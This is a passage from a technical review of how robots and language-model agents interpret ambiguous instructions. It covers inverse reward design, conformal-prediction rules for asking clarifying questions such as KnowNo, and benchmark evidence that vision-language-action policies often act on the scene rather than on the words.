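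The data came from a flight-booking game in which one player had a hidden reward function with eight weights, for features such as airline, price and number of stops. That player saw three flights and typed a request for the best one. Over the following rounds, each with new flights, the other player could guess or ask for another request. Some requests revealed little beyond the immediate choice ("i like the flight that is $64"), while others listed several likes and dislikes. Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 utterances in 813 games and kept the 91 highest-scoring games for testing.

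The test was how often the inferred reward picked the right flight from new sets of three, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. Reasoning from the chosen flight alone gave 52.8%, from the wording alone 57.8%, and from both 59.1%. The combined result is about as good as knowing three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the others. Using whichever single source worked better in each round would have given 62.9%, so some utterances are better read as instructions and others as descriptions, and the model often failed to identify which.

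Using the action as well as the wording gained only 1.3 points, and the test used only the games in which the players had understood each other best. The wording helped most after one or two utterances, which is closest to the case of a single instruction. People tended to mention their strongest preferences first and then repeat them, while each new choice of flight gave some evidence about all eight features.

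### Rewards as evidence about their designer

Engineers who write a reward function as code also leave things out. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should treat the written function, the proxy reward, as evidence about the true reward and trust it only in the kind of environment for which the designer wrote it. Their likelihood formula is

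P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\*ᵀφ(ξ)]), with ξ drawn from π(ξ | w̃, M̃)

The proxy has weights w̃, the true reward has weights w\*, and M̃ is the training environment. The path a robot would take there if it pursued the proxy is ξ, and φ(ξ) counts what that path crosses. A designer is more likely to write a given proxy if it produces behaviour in training that scores well under the true reward. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

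In one example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt to grass. She tests her reward on terrain made of dirt and grass, and it works. The robot later meets lava, which her reward does not penalise, and a robot that takes the reward literally drives straight through. No path in training crossed lava, so the lava entry in φ(ξ) was always zero. True lava weights of −10 and +10 would both add zero to the sum, so they make Alice's proxy reward equally likely. The robot can infer that she dislikes grass, because some training paths crossed it, but it can't infer whether she wants it to avoid lava.

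A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava may still enter the lava if it maximises the average reward over all the possibilities, because very good and very bad values could cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample plausible reward functions and score each step by the lowest value any of them gave. In simple grid worlds, this reliably kept the robot off the lava.

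The method also worked when the robot had 50 raw measurements per square instead of terrain labels and the designer had fitted the reward directly to those measurements. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted every square into the familiar types and the designer's reward used those labels. The robot then had to find rewards on the raw measurements that matched behaviour planned from the labels, which was harder. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable. The method can find the true reward only if something close to it is among the candidates.

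Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the designer to a speaker in RSA and the proxy to an utterance. The comparison also suggests how a robot should treat a spoken instruction. If someone says "put the mug on the coaster" while looking at an otherwise empty table, the robot can't tell from the sentence whether they would mind it carrying coffee over a laptop. If a laptop later appears on the table, the robot should treat it as Alice's robot should treat lava, as something the speaker did not consider. The speaker's failure to mention the laptop would be evidence that they don't mind only if they had seen it there and could foresee the robot's path, and even then the evidence would be weak.

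Some omissions can't be inferred from what was said. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a flight-shopping program whose designer would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Penalties for price and stops are enough to select the right flight from the training examples, so she doesn't notice that she left out overnight flights. Her reward function shows which flight she considers best but not how she would rank the others, and a person who saw only that function couldn't tell either. The paper's remedy is to ask her, by having her choose between reward functions that would lead the program to buy different second-rate flights.

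### When the model of the speaker is wrong

All these inferences rest on assumptions about how people choose their words. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) study what happens when a robot's assumption is wrong. In their terms, a literal human just pursues a goal, while a pedagogic human acts to teach the goal to a literal robot. Milli and Dragan prove that a robot always does worse when it mistakes a literal human for a pedagogic one than when it mistakes a pedagogic human for a literal one.

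The literal robot's assumptions are correct for a literal human, so no other robot does better with that human, including one that expects a teacher. A teacher chooses behaviour to help the literal robot, so a teacher and a literal robot do at least as well together as a literal human and a literal robot. Literal interpretation therefore looks like the safer default.

The mushroom studies partly support this. In the preliminary simulations, the speaker considered only the visible patch, and a listener that assumed a longer horizon overgeneralised and earned less than a literal one. With real participants, though, the literal listener did worst, earning 0.79 in a random patch, compared with 0.83 for a listener that always assumed H = 1 and 0.91 for one that always assumed H = 4. A rough model of the speaker was better than none there, perhaps because the participants were trying to help and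 had only a few things they could say.

The menu also depends on two unstated assumptions, that the listener knows exactly what "spotted" means and that it knows colour and texture are the only features that matter. Neither holds for "put the mug gently on the coaster", because "gently" has no single meaning and the robot's list of features might not include the coffee. If the list omits a feature that matters, a robot using Bayes' rule will attribute the speaker's choice to the listed features with high confidence.

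### Larger worlds

Later work replaced the fixed dictionary with a language model. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant that uses a person's actions as well as their words. For every possible goal, CLIPS computes a joint plan for the person and the assistant, and a language model estimates how likely someone with that plan is to say the observed sentence. If a person sets out three plates and says "Could you get the forks and knives?", CLIPS infers that they need three of each.

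In a grid puzzle with four possible goals, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 from the words alone and 0.31 from the actions alone. Human raters averaged 0.67. In a simulated household, CLIPS averaged 0.63, compared with 0.37 from the words alone and 0.25 from the actions alone. But the method enumerates every possible goal, and the household problems had only 6 to 12. A real kitchen has far more, and most are hard to list in advance.

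A language model can skip the enumeration and reason about the speaker in ordinary text, but this has worked poorly so far. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 400 household scenes from the HandMeThat v2 benchmark. The model reads what a person has been doing, followed by a request such as "hand me the dusty one", and must pick the right object. The FISER prompting method has it infer the person's goal before planning its own actions. GPT-5 succeeded in 81% of cases when the request was unambiguous, 18% when it had to infer the goal from the person's earlier actions, and 8% when it also had to reason about the choice of words.

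The text described every relevant object, so poor perception cannot explain these failures. Adding generated stories and pictures of the scene made no significant difference. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

### Tests with robot arms

Work on physical robots supplements the instruction with other evidence. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) combines instructions with demonstrations for a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. The instruction "stay away" does not specify from what, and a curved path by itself could mean several things. The system gives a language model the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest possible path, and prompts it to explain why the paths differ. If the demonstration bends around the laptop, the instruction likely means "stay away from the laptop".

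In simulation, the correct meaning was among the model's suggestions 76.4% of the time. There were only three things to avoid or approach, and each instruction concerned just one of them.

A second language-model step marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for the instruction. Training then penalises the reward function if its score changes when one of the other numbers changes. Hwang and colleagues tested this on data from a real arm, using 1,200 demonstrations by two experts. It reduced the loss from choosing the wrong path by 44.8% compared with a reward function that took the instruction as an extra input. When every mark was correct, the reduction was 59.4%. The real-arm test compared ways of using the marks, and the vague instructions were tested only in simulation. The 19 numbers include the positions of the laptop and the person, which a household robot would first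 have to measure.

FLEX, a method from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), does not assume that the robot already knows the right features. After a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add distance to the laptop as a feature, broaden it to cover all electronics, and remove features that seem irrelevant. Demonstrations then determine how much each feature counts. In simulation and with corrections from real people, FLEX earned more reward than methods that could make only one kind of edit. However, the person must see the robot do something wrong before correcting it, and by then the coffee may already have spilled.

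Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, also used repeated comments, in a user study with a small robot arm. People commented on 20 movements and preferred this to choosing the better of two movements each time. But their ratings of the robot's learned behaviour fell between the fifth comment and the tenth, so more comments from the same person did not always bring the robot closer to what that person wanted.

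## Asking the speaker when an instruction is ambiguous

A robot that can ask questions isn't limited to the information in the original instruction. It can't tell from the request for the large blue mug whether the speaker cares about colour or size, but it can find out by asking, "Do you want it because it's blue or because it's large?" Asking before acting can also prevent mistakes, such as spilling the coffee, that a correction during the movement might come too late to stop.

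Answering a robot's question takes the speaker's time and attention, and how disruptive it is depends partly on when the robot asks. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bailey and colleagues interrupted people who were working at a computer. Interruptions in the middle of a task caused more errors, slower work and more anxiety than interruptions at natural breaks. But *EgoAsk* (2026) points out that if questions are saved for later, the person may have to reconstruct what they were doing with an object and why.

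The number of questions an agent asks only roughly indicates the burden on the speaker. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), people compared pairs of conversations with text-based agents. When one conversation contained more questions, people rated its questions as more burdensome 90.8% of the time, but rated the whole conversation as more tiring only 62.5% of the time. When both contained the same number of questions, people found the conversation more tiring if its questions had not been worth asking. A robot therefore needs a rule for deciding when a question is worth asking.

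### KnowNo and conformal prediction

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, proposed such a rule, called KnowNo. It works in four steps:

1. A language model receives the instruction and a written list of the objects in view, and proposes four different next actions. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model receives the options as a multiple-choice question and has to answer with one letter. The probability it assigns to each letter becomes that option's score.
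3. The software discards every option that scores below a threshold.
4. If exactly one option survives, the robot carries it out. If several survive, it asks the person to choose among them.

The letters matter because the probability of a whole sentence depends on its length. When Ren and colleagues scored full sentences instead of letters, the robot asked for help more often in every simulated setting.

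The threshold cannot simply be a round number such as 0.5, because a language model may be right more or less often than its probabilities suggest. KnowNo sets it by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses example situations with known answers. Ren and colleagues used N = 400 of these calibration examples. For each situation xᵢ with correct option yᵢ, they computed

κᵢ = 1 − f(xᵢ, yᵢ)

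where f is the score, so κ is large when the model gave the correct option little weight. The user chooses an acceptable error rate ε. The cut-off q̂ is then

q̂ = the k-th smallest of κ₁, …, κ_N, with k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. In a new situation x, the surviving options are

C(x) = { y : f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q̂ }

and the guarantee is that they include the correct option y\* with probability

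P(y\* ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε

With ε = 0.15, k is 341. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its κ is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than the 341st smallest is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. This chance is an average over possible calibration sets. Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter cut-off so that the guarantee would hold with 99% probability for the particular set they had collected.

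One of their examples is "place the bowl in the microwave", said in front of a plastic bowl and a metal one. Suppose that the language model produces these scores (the numbers are invented), with the remaining 0.03 going to "an option not listed here":

| Option | Score |
|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.37 |
| Put the plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.08 |
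| Put the metal bowl next to the microwave | 0.04 |

If calibration at ε = 0.15 gave q̂ = 0.80, the threshold would be 0.20. The first two options would meet it, so the robot would ask which bowl to use. If the user accepted more errors, with ε = 0.25, the threshold might rise to 0.40. Only the plastic bowl would meet it, and the robot would go ahead without asking. With ε = 0.05, the threshold might fall to 0.07, and the robot would also offer a third option that hardly anyone would want.

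### How well KnowNo worked

A simulated robot arm that moved blocks and bowls, with a target success rate of 85%, asked for help more often with some kinds of vague instructions than with others. It asked in 18% of trials when the instruction used an unusual name for an object, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, in 69% when the direction was vague ("next to"), and in 79% when the number was vague ("a few blocks").

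Ren and colleagues also ran two tests with physical robots. In one, an arm sorted toy food by a person's tastes, which the instruction only partly revealed. In the other, a mobile robot worked at an office kitchen counter.

| Test | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 75 | 76 | 74 | 92 |
| Sorting, never asking | – | 41 | 38 | 0 |
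| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85 | 87 | 76 | 67 |
| Kitchen, never asking | – | 62 | 51 | 0 |

The plans met their targets, but the kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes that the robot can perform it. Under a simpler rule, which added options until their total score passed a set level, the robot had to ask questions in 81% of kitchen trials to produce equally good plans. When GPT-3.5, whose multiple-choice answers favoured certain letters, replaced the language model, the question rate rose to 86% but plan success stayed at 87%, because conformal prediction compensates for a poorer model by having the robot ask more often.

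The guarantee depends on new situations resembling the calibration examples. A threshold set in an office kitchen is not guaranteed to work in a nursery, and labelling 400 new examples took about an hour and a half for single actions and four hours for sequences. Even in the kitchen where the threshold was set, 85% is an average over all requests, so a robot could meet it while being nearly perfect with drinks and wrong most of the time about what may go in the microwave.

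The proposed actions must also include the right one. The fifth option, "an option not listed here", relaxes this requirement because a person who sees it can supply the missing action, but the model has to give that option enough weight for it to be kept. The person also has to answer correctly, and the written list of objects has to be complete.

KnowNo can also make the robot ask a question when the answer doesn't matter. If someone wants a cola and either a Coke or a Pepsi would do, both options may remain, and the robot will ask which one. Under certain conditions the method minimises the average number of remaining options, but not necessarily the number of questions.

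### Weighing a question against a mistake

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, proposed a measure that penalises needless questions:

U = accuracy / (1 + questions per task)

In one study, robots assisted simulated people in simulated homes over several days. One version used a few written examples to decide whether to ask a question. It asked most often and was highly accurate. A version trained by reinforcement learning was also accurate but asked less often.

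However, the formula penalizes questions heavily. A robot that asks one question per task can't score above 0.5, even if it never makes a mistake. By this measure, KnowNo's plans in the kitchen score 0.87/1.67 = 0.52, whereas the robot that never asked scores 0.62. Few people would prefer the second robot if its mistakes included putting metal bowls in the microwave. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measure penalizes every question equally. It also penalizes every mistake equally, which seems the more serious simplification.

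A more direct approach is to estimate what each question would gain. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, define the value of asking about a topic z, after a conversation h, as

g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

where Q is the expected result if the agent asks and V is the expected result if it carries on by itself. The agent asks only if its estimate of g is positive. Suppose that a robot has to choose between two mugs, that fetching the wrong one would waste 40 seconds and that a question takes 5. A random guess wastes 20 seconds on average, so asking saves 15. If either mug would do, a guess wastes nothing and asking loses 5 seconds.

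Huang and colleagues trained the estimate by continuing a conversation from the same point with and without the question and comparing the results. On a set of instructions where only some lacked important details, the trained agent asked a question for 85.6% of the incomplete ones. Over the whole set, it was right about whether to ask 84% of the time, up from 66% before training. Other methods asked about as often but judged the need less accurately, so a high rate of questions does not show that an agent recognises missing information. CLEAT has been tested only with text agents and simulated users. Its training needs many continuations of the same conversation, which a robot can't collect from a person in a kitchen.

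### Choosing what to ask

*Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) describes a robot that first moves to get a better view and asks only if the person's intention is still unclear. Seeing a second mug behind the kettle, or a name printed on the far side of a mug, may be enough for the robot to tell which one the speaker meant without asking.

If a question is necessary, some questions narrow down the possibilities more than others. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, measure this by how much an answer is expected to reduce entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

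IG(a) = H(C) − H(C | a)

Here C is the set of candidate objects and a is an attribute such as colour. With four equally likely mugs, the uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two are blue, one is white and one is red, asking about colour leaves two candidates half the time and one otherwise, so the remaining uncertainty averages 0.5 bits and the gain is 1.5 bits. If all four are ceramic, asking about the material gains nothing. If each has a different slogan, asking about the slogan gains the full 2 bits.

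When attributes tie, the system picks the one that people find easiest to remember. The ranking comes from 1,200 people who looked at pictures of objects, closed the pictures and ranked the attributes from memory. Colour came first for cups and printed text for books and drinks, while size came last in every category.

In a test with photographs of 120 scenes, one answer from a person was enough to identify the right object in 88.5% of cases with the new method, compared with 79.4% when the vision-language model Gemini 3.0 Pro could ask any question and 73.7% when it had to choose a single attribute to ask about on its own. People also found the new method's questions easiest to answer. The test didn't try information gain without the memory ranking, so we can't tell how much the ranking contributed. It included only scenes in which one well-chosen question could identify the object, and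 it left out objects that the model had failed to detect.

"Tidy the desk" doesn't specify where dozens of things should go, and a question about one attribute won't help much. *CLARA* (Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of request. (An unrelated 2023 system, also called CLARA, classifies commands as clear or ambiguous.) In the 2026 paper, a chatbot asks where things should go, and the software then edits a photograph of the desk to show the planned result. The person can approve the picture or continue the conversation. The picture can expose a misunderstanding that neither side had noticed, which a question about a known ambiguity can't do.

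Six people rated how well the final picture matched what they wanted on a scale from 1 to 5, and no robot moved anything. CLARA averaged 2.90, while Gemini 2.0, which drew its picture without asking questions, averaged 1.40. When Gemini received the answers that CLARA's chatbot had collected, its average rose to 2.97, so the gain came from the questions rather than from CLARA's way of making pictures. Both 2.90 and 2.97 are below the middle of the scale. Bekris and colleagues did the work in early 2025, and image generators have improved since.

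### From the answer to the movement

*Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines conversation with control of a real robot arm. A vision-language model with 2 billion parameters talks to the person, and a separate network produces the movements. If the person says "put the fruit on the plate" when there are several fruits, the model outputs an ambiguity marker, which keeps the arm still, and asks a question. After the answer, it writes a complete instruction, such as "put the peach on the plate". It then checks that the object is there and either lets the arm move or refuses.

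Over 11 tasks with 20 attempts each, Ask-to-Clarify succeeded in 82.7% of attempts, compared with 79.1% for π0, which received the complete instruction from the start. The difference is 8 attempts out of 220 and may be due to chance, but the comparison shows that a short conversation can make up for an incomplete instruction. Ask-to-Clarify did about equally well when it received the complete instruction, so its conversations introduced few errors. However, the tasks all began with an ambiguous instruction, so the success rate does not show how often the system would ask unnecessary questions.

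Lin and colleagues had to teach their system to converse first, then keep the conversational model fixed while they trained the movements. When they let that model continue learning during movement training, it lost its ability to resolve ambiguity and every task failed.

People also give new instructions while a robot is still carrying out an old one. *CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes a household system that can interrupt the current job, queue the new one, merge the two, or ask the speaker a question. It asks whenever the new instruction doesn't match exactly one of the robot's skills or leaves the location unclear. In a home with two tables, "Wipe the table" would prompt a question with a short list of possible answers. Each step of the current job has a label specifying whether the robot may stop immediately, at the next safe point or only at the end, so that a new request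 doesn't make it drop a mug it is carrying.

On 120 written test cases, CIRRA chose the right response in 74.2%, compared with 44.2% for the best system that rewrote its whole plan. Of CIRRA's 31 errors, 28 arose when the language model translated the sentence into steps, and most of the errors led to an unnecessary question rather than a wrong action. A larger language model raised CIRRA's score to 91.6%, but the same model scored 87.5% when it chose one of the four responses directly, so much of CIRRA's advantage disappeared. On a real humanoid, CIRRA chose correctly in 95.6% of 125 trials, which covered interrupting, queuing and merging but no cases that called for a question.

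### What asking cannot fix

A robot can't ask about an ambiguity it hasn't detected. Models that judge instructions against scanned rooms often miss a second mug or count one mug twice, and most methods for asking questions start from a correct list of objects. Ren and colleagues, for instance, kept certain dark-coloured toy foods out of the same scene because their detector confused them. If the detector misses the metal bowl, "place the bowl in the microwave" appears to have only one meaning, and KnowNo won't ask which bowl to use. It also won't ask when the language model is confidently wrong and only the wrong option remains. The guarantee limits how often this happens, but the user gets no warning when it does.

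The person may not know the answer either. Somebody who asks for a book they saw last week may remember its colour but not its size, and if they guess wrong, the robot would act on the guess without checking it and go to the wrong shelf. KnowNo doesn't protect against this, because its guarantee assumes correct answers. Questions about movement are harder still, because few people can describe a grip or a force in words. The robot would probably learn more from a demonstration, or from the person's choice between two movements it performs, than from a verbal answer.

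Finally, a correct answer is useless if the policy does not act on it. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a traveller wanted "the same airline logo on every plane". Before training, the agent copied the phrase into a flight search, which failed. After training, it booked all the flights with one airline. Robot policies can fail even when the instruction is complete. When Lin and colleagues gave the VLA OpenVLA-OFT complete instructions for their 11 tasks, it succeeded in only 20.5% of attempts. They attribute this to how the network represents instructions. With the same camera image, its representations of the apple, orange and peach instructions were more than 98% similar. The word "peach" hardly changed the signal that controlled the arm, whether the word came in the first instruction or in reply to a question.

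## Whether trained robots act on the words or on the scene

A robot that makes the same movement for "apple" and "peach" may never have needed to tell the words apart in training. If a mug and a coaster appear together only in recordings of "put the mug on the coaster", the picture is enough to predict the movement, and a network can learn to ignore the sentence.

### The vision shortcut

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, call this habit the vision shortcut and describe it with Bayes' rule:

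π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) · p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

Here v is the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The first factor is the probability of the action given the image alone. The fraction is the probability of the instruction given both the image and the action, divided by its probability given the image alone. If ten tasks are equally common in a scene, p(ℓ | v) is 1/10, so an action that fits only the requested task makes the fraction 10, and an action that fits only another task makes it 0. If the scene has only ever had one task, the fraction is always 1, and the best policy depends only on the image.

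To measure how well a robot can perform without reading instructions, Lian and colleagues trained one policy with instructions and another with the instructions hidden. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, the policy trained with instructions succeeded in 47.8% of attempts and the other in 44.6%.

They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Researchers mostly use four of its suites, each with ten tasks. The first two numeric columns below give the success rates in percent.

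| LIBERO suite | Trained with instructions | Trained without instructions | π0.5 with a generic command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 | 47.8 |
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 | 56.2 |
| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 | 72.8 |

Hiding the instructions made little difference except on Goal, where all ten tasks start from the same arrangement of objects. There the policy did about as well as a robot that picks one of the ten tasks at random.

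A high score without instructions proves that a benchmark doesn't require them, but a policy trained with instructions may still use them. The last column comes from *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which describes a test of π0.5, a policy trained on real instructions, in which a single generic command such as "do something" replaced every instruction. π0.5 failed about half the time on Spatial and Object, although the picture alone would have been enough. It had evidently come to depend partly on the words, or else the unfamiliar command disrupted it.

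### Scene entropy

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, propose a measure of how much a robot needs the words. Scene entropy is the average uncertainty about the task that remains after one has seen the starting scene:

H = −Σₛ p(s) Σₜ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s)

where p(s) is the share of training demonstrations that start from scene s, and p(t | s) is the share of those that show task t. If every task has the same number of demonstrations, this becomes

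H = Σₛ (Kₛ / K) · log₂ Kₛ

where Kₛ is the number of tasks that share scene s and K is the total number of tasks. A scene with a single task adds nothing, because log₂ 1 = 0.

Guo and colleagues built a simulated benchmark, RoboFollow, with 75 training tasks in six groups. The tasks in a group share a starting scene, and the groups contain 16, 16, 16, 16, 7 and 4 tasks. The scene entropy is therefore

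H = (64/75) · 4 + (7/75) · 2.807 + (4/75) · 2 = 3.782 bits

The four LIBERO suites average only 0.880 bits. Spatial and Object have 0 bits, Goal has log₂ 10 = 3.322, and Long has 0.200 because only two of its tasks share a scene.

High entropy forces a policy to use the instruction, but not necessarily to use it well. A network could learn sixteen sentences as sixteen labels, each attached to one movement, without learning what "left" or "red" contributes. RoboFollow therefore tests each policy at four levels. In one group of tasks, the robot has to find a block by its position relative to other objects:

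- **L0:** The scene and the instruction are as in training, for example "pick up the block to the right of the red ball".
- **L1:** The instruction stays the same, but the red and green balls have changed places, so a different block is now correct.
- **L2:** The scene stays the same, but the instruction refers to "the block to the left of the red cylinder", which is the same block as in L0. Training included "left" and "red cylinder" but never this combination.
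- **L3:** Both the scene and the instruction change.

Other groups test object properties such as colour and size, constraints on the path and final orientation, and simple logic ("if A then do B else do C"). Every movement the tests require also occurs in training, so an unfamiliar motion can't explain a failure.

Guo and colleagues score intent and execution separately. The intent score measures whether the robot goes for the right object, place, path or logical branch, and the execution score measures whether it completes the grasp, transport or placement. A robot that reaches for the right block and drops it gets credit for intent, while one that reaches the right final state after going for a wrong object loses credit. A fifth of the score depends on stopping once the task is done.

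### Results on RoboFollow

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned nine existing policies on 3,750 demonstrations, 50 per task. The table gives intent scores, averaged over the four kinds of test, for six of these policies and for π0.5 with an empty instruction.

| Policy | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.1 | 56.0 | 38.5 | 36.1 |
| ACoT-VLA | 92.7 | 46.5 | 39.4 | 35.5 |
| π0 | 93.6 | 43.5 | 26.7 | 29.8 |
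| Motus | 67.7 | 29.7 | 24.1 | 25.8 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 64.1 | 22.4 | 22.3 | 22.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 17.5 | 10.0 | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| π0.5, empty instruction | 14.9 | 8.0 | 14.3 | 12.0 |

Clumsy movement explains little of the decline for π0.5, because its execution score averaged 53.0 over all the tests, close to its average intent score of 55.7. π0.5 did use the words, since an empty instruction lowered its intent score in the familiar scenes from 92.1 to 14.9. It needed the instruction to select a movement, but it could not reliably recombine the instruction's parts or apply them to a new arrangement.

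The spatial tests give the clearest sign of this. After the balls changed places, π0's intent score fell from 98.2 to 0, and five other policies also scored 0. A robot choosing at random would sometimes have been right, so the zeros suggest that these policies went to a remembered place.

On new wordings of path constraints (L2), none of the nine policies completed more than 2% of its attempts. For example, training included "avoid passing over the red slab", and the test used "pass over the green slab", which called for the same route. Intent scores on these tests were mostly around 30, so the policies got some stages right before they failed.

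In a small test on a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with instructions from training and 6 of 40 with new instructions about the same objects. The two sets of instructions had different mixes of picking and stacking tasks, which may explain some of the drop.

### Words as labels for familiar movements

A policy that treats sentences as labels should respond to a changed request with another movement from its training, not with random motion. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, found this pattern in 381 rollouts of π0.5 with altered LIBERO scenes or instructions. In 69% of them, the robot performed the scene's original task, another trained task or a mixture of the two. When asked to put a plate on the cabinet, for example, it grasped a bowl cleanly and put that there instead. It followed the new request, at least approximately, in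 27% of rollouts and moved incoherently in 4%.

The camera images still guided the details of the movement. When Chen and colleagues shifted the target by 10 centimetres, the arm adjusted. In all nine trials where they swapped two objects and also shifted them, the arm tracked whichever object was now in the familiar place.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated two kinds of shortcut by asking VLAs for a different object in a familiar LIBERO scene. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to where the scene's original task had always begun, so the new words had almost no effect. π0, π0-FAST and, in most attempts, π0.5 did respond to the new object's name, but they went to where that object had stood during training rather than to where it was now.

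π0.5 could nevertheless locate the moved object. Inside the network, the word can influence the action through the image, by marking the patches that show the named object, or it can influence the action directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each pathway in turn in 200 attempts with moved objects. Without any blocking, the arm reached the right object 29 times. This fell to 0 when they blocked the pathway through the image, and rose to 64 when they blocked the direct one. In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts without the direct pathway. The memory of the old place was therefore nearly useless in familiar scenes and harmful in new ones.

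They used this finding to correct the policy while it runs, without retraining. At each step, the software computes

ṽ = v + 5·v_g − v_d

where v is the network's usual prediction (the direction in which to refine the planned movement), v_g is the part that depends on the pathway through the image, and v_d is the part that depends on the direct pathway. On one set of tasks with moved objects, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The correction works only for objects that the network can match to their names. It did nothing for a bottle of barbecue sauce, whose name hardly directed the network's attention to the right patches.

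### Why paraphrases matter in some tests

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Para*, found that paraphrasing an instruction lowers success rates, which should not happen if a policy takes its task from the picture. They wrote 4,092 new versions of LIBERO instructions, such as "fire up the stove" for "turn on the stove", and tested seven model configurations. Success fell by between 22.8 and 51.9 percentage points, with π0.5 dropping from 97.6% to 71.4%.

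New names for objects caused most of the drop in success. Substitutions such as "range" for "stove" lowered success by 20 to 51 points. Indirect requests such as "the stove is still off" also lowered it. In 80% to 96% of the failures, the arm took a path quite unlike that of the correct task, so the policies had usually attempted the wrong task rather than made a mistake in carrying out the right one.

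The explanation is probably that Kim and colleagues used only the Goal suite, where the scene is always the same and only the sentence identifies the task. If a policy has learned "stove" as part of a task's label, an instruction with "range" may match another task's label better, or none. In a suite where each scene has its own task, the policy can use the picture to identify the task despite an unfamiliar word. Results for OpenVLA-OFT in *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) mostly fit this account. With altered instructions, the policy succeeded in 99.0% of attempts on Object, 87.0% on Long and 80.5% on Spatial, but only 53.2% on Goal. The Spatial score is lower than one would expect if the policy relied on the picture alone, so unusual wording probably reduces success somewhat even when the scene identifies the task.

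*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) helps to show which words have an effect. The study applied a technique called activation patching to two policies, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, using 10,000 moments from recordings of LIBERO's Long suite. Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instruction and had the network predict a movement, then repeated the prediction with one layer's internal results copied from a run with the original instruction. If the copy changes the prediction error a great deal, that layer carries information from the instruction that affects the movement.

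Both policies reacted relatively weakly to synonyms, broader terms such as "fruit" for "apple", and even the names of objects that were not in the scene. They reacted strongly to empty instructions and reversed directions, such as "right" for "left". The weak reaction to absent objects is less surprising given the suite's scene entropy of 0.2 bits, which means the picture nearly always determines the task.

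The method measures errors against the original demonstration, so a strong reaction to "right" shows that the word influenced the movement, but not that the robot would have gone right. Wulff and Cangelosi also relied largely on a faster approximation of activation patching. Its results correlated strongly with those of the exact method for GR00T N1.7 (0.95) but barely for π0.5 (0.09), where the two methods gave effects of opposite sign for reversed directions. The ranking of words is therefore less certain for π0.5.

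### Attempts to make the words count

The obvious remedy is to add training tasks that share a scene. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) first wrote 59 new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of attempts on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. When the new instruction changed only the destination, such as from the plate to the stove, the model failed in all 260 attempts.

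Further training on one new task raised success on that task from 0% (3.75% in the detailed results) to 90%. Training on six tasks, five of them new, raised success on the new ones from 0% to 28%. When Hou and Zhao added the other LIBERO tasks, for a total of 45, success on the new tasks reached only 4%.

Hou and Zhao acknowledge that the 90% is not evidence of understanding, because a policy with one task can memorise it. The lower figures may partly reflect the modest training, which adjusted a small set of added parameters on one graphics card.

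LangForce, the method of Lian and colleagues, instead changes what training rewards. It adds 64 tokens that carry all the information from the VLM to the network that produces the movement. In one pass these tokens come before the instruction, so they can draw only on the image. In another they come after it and can draw on both. Besides the usual imitation objective, training increases

log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

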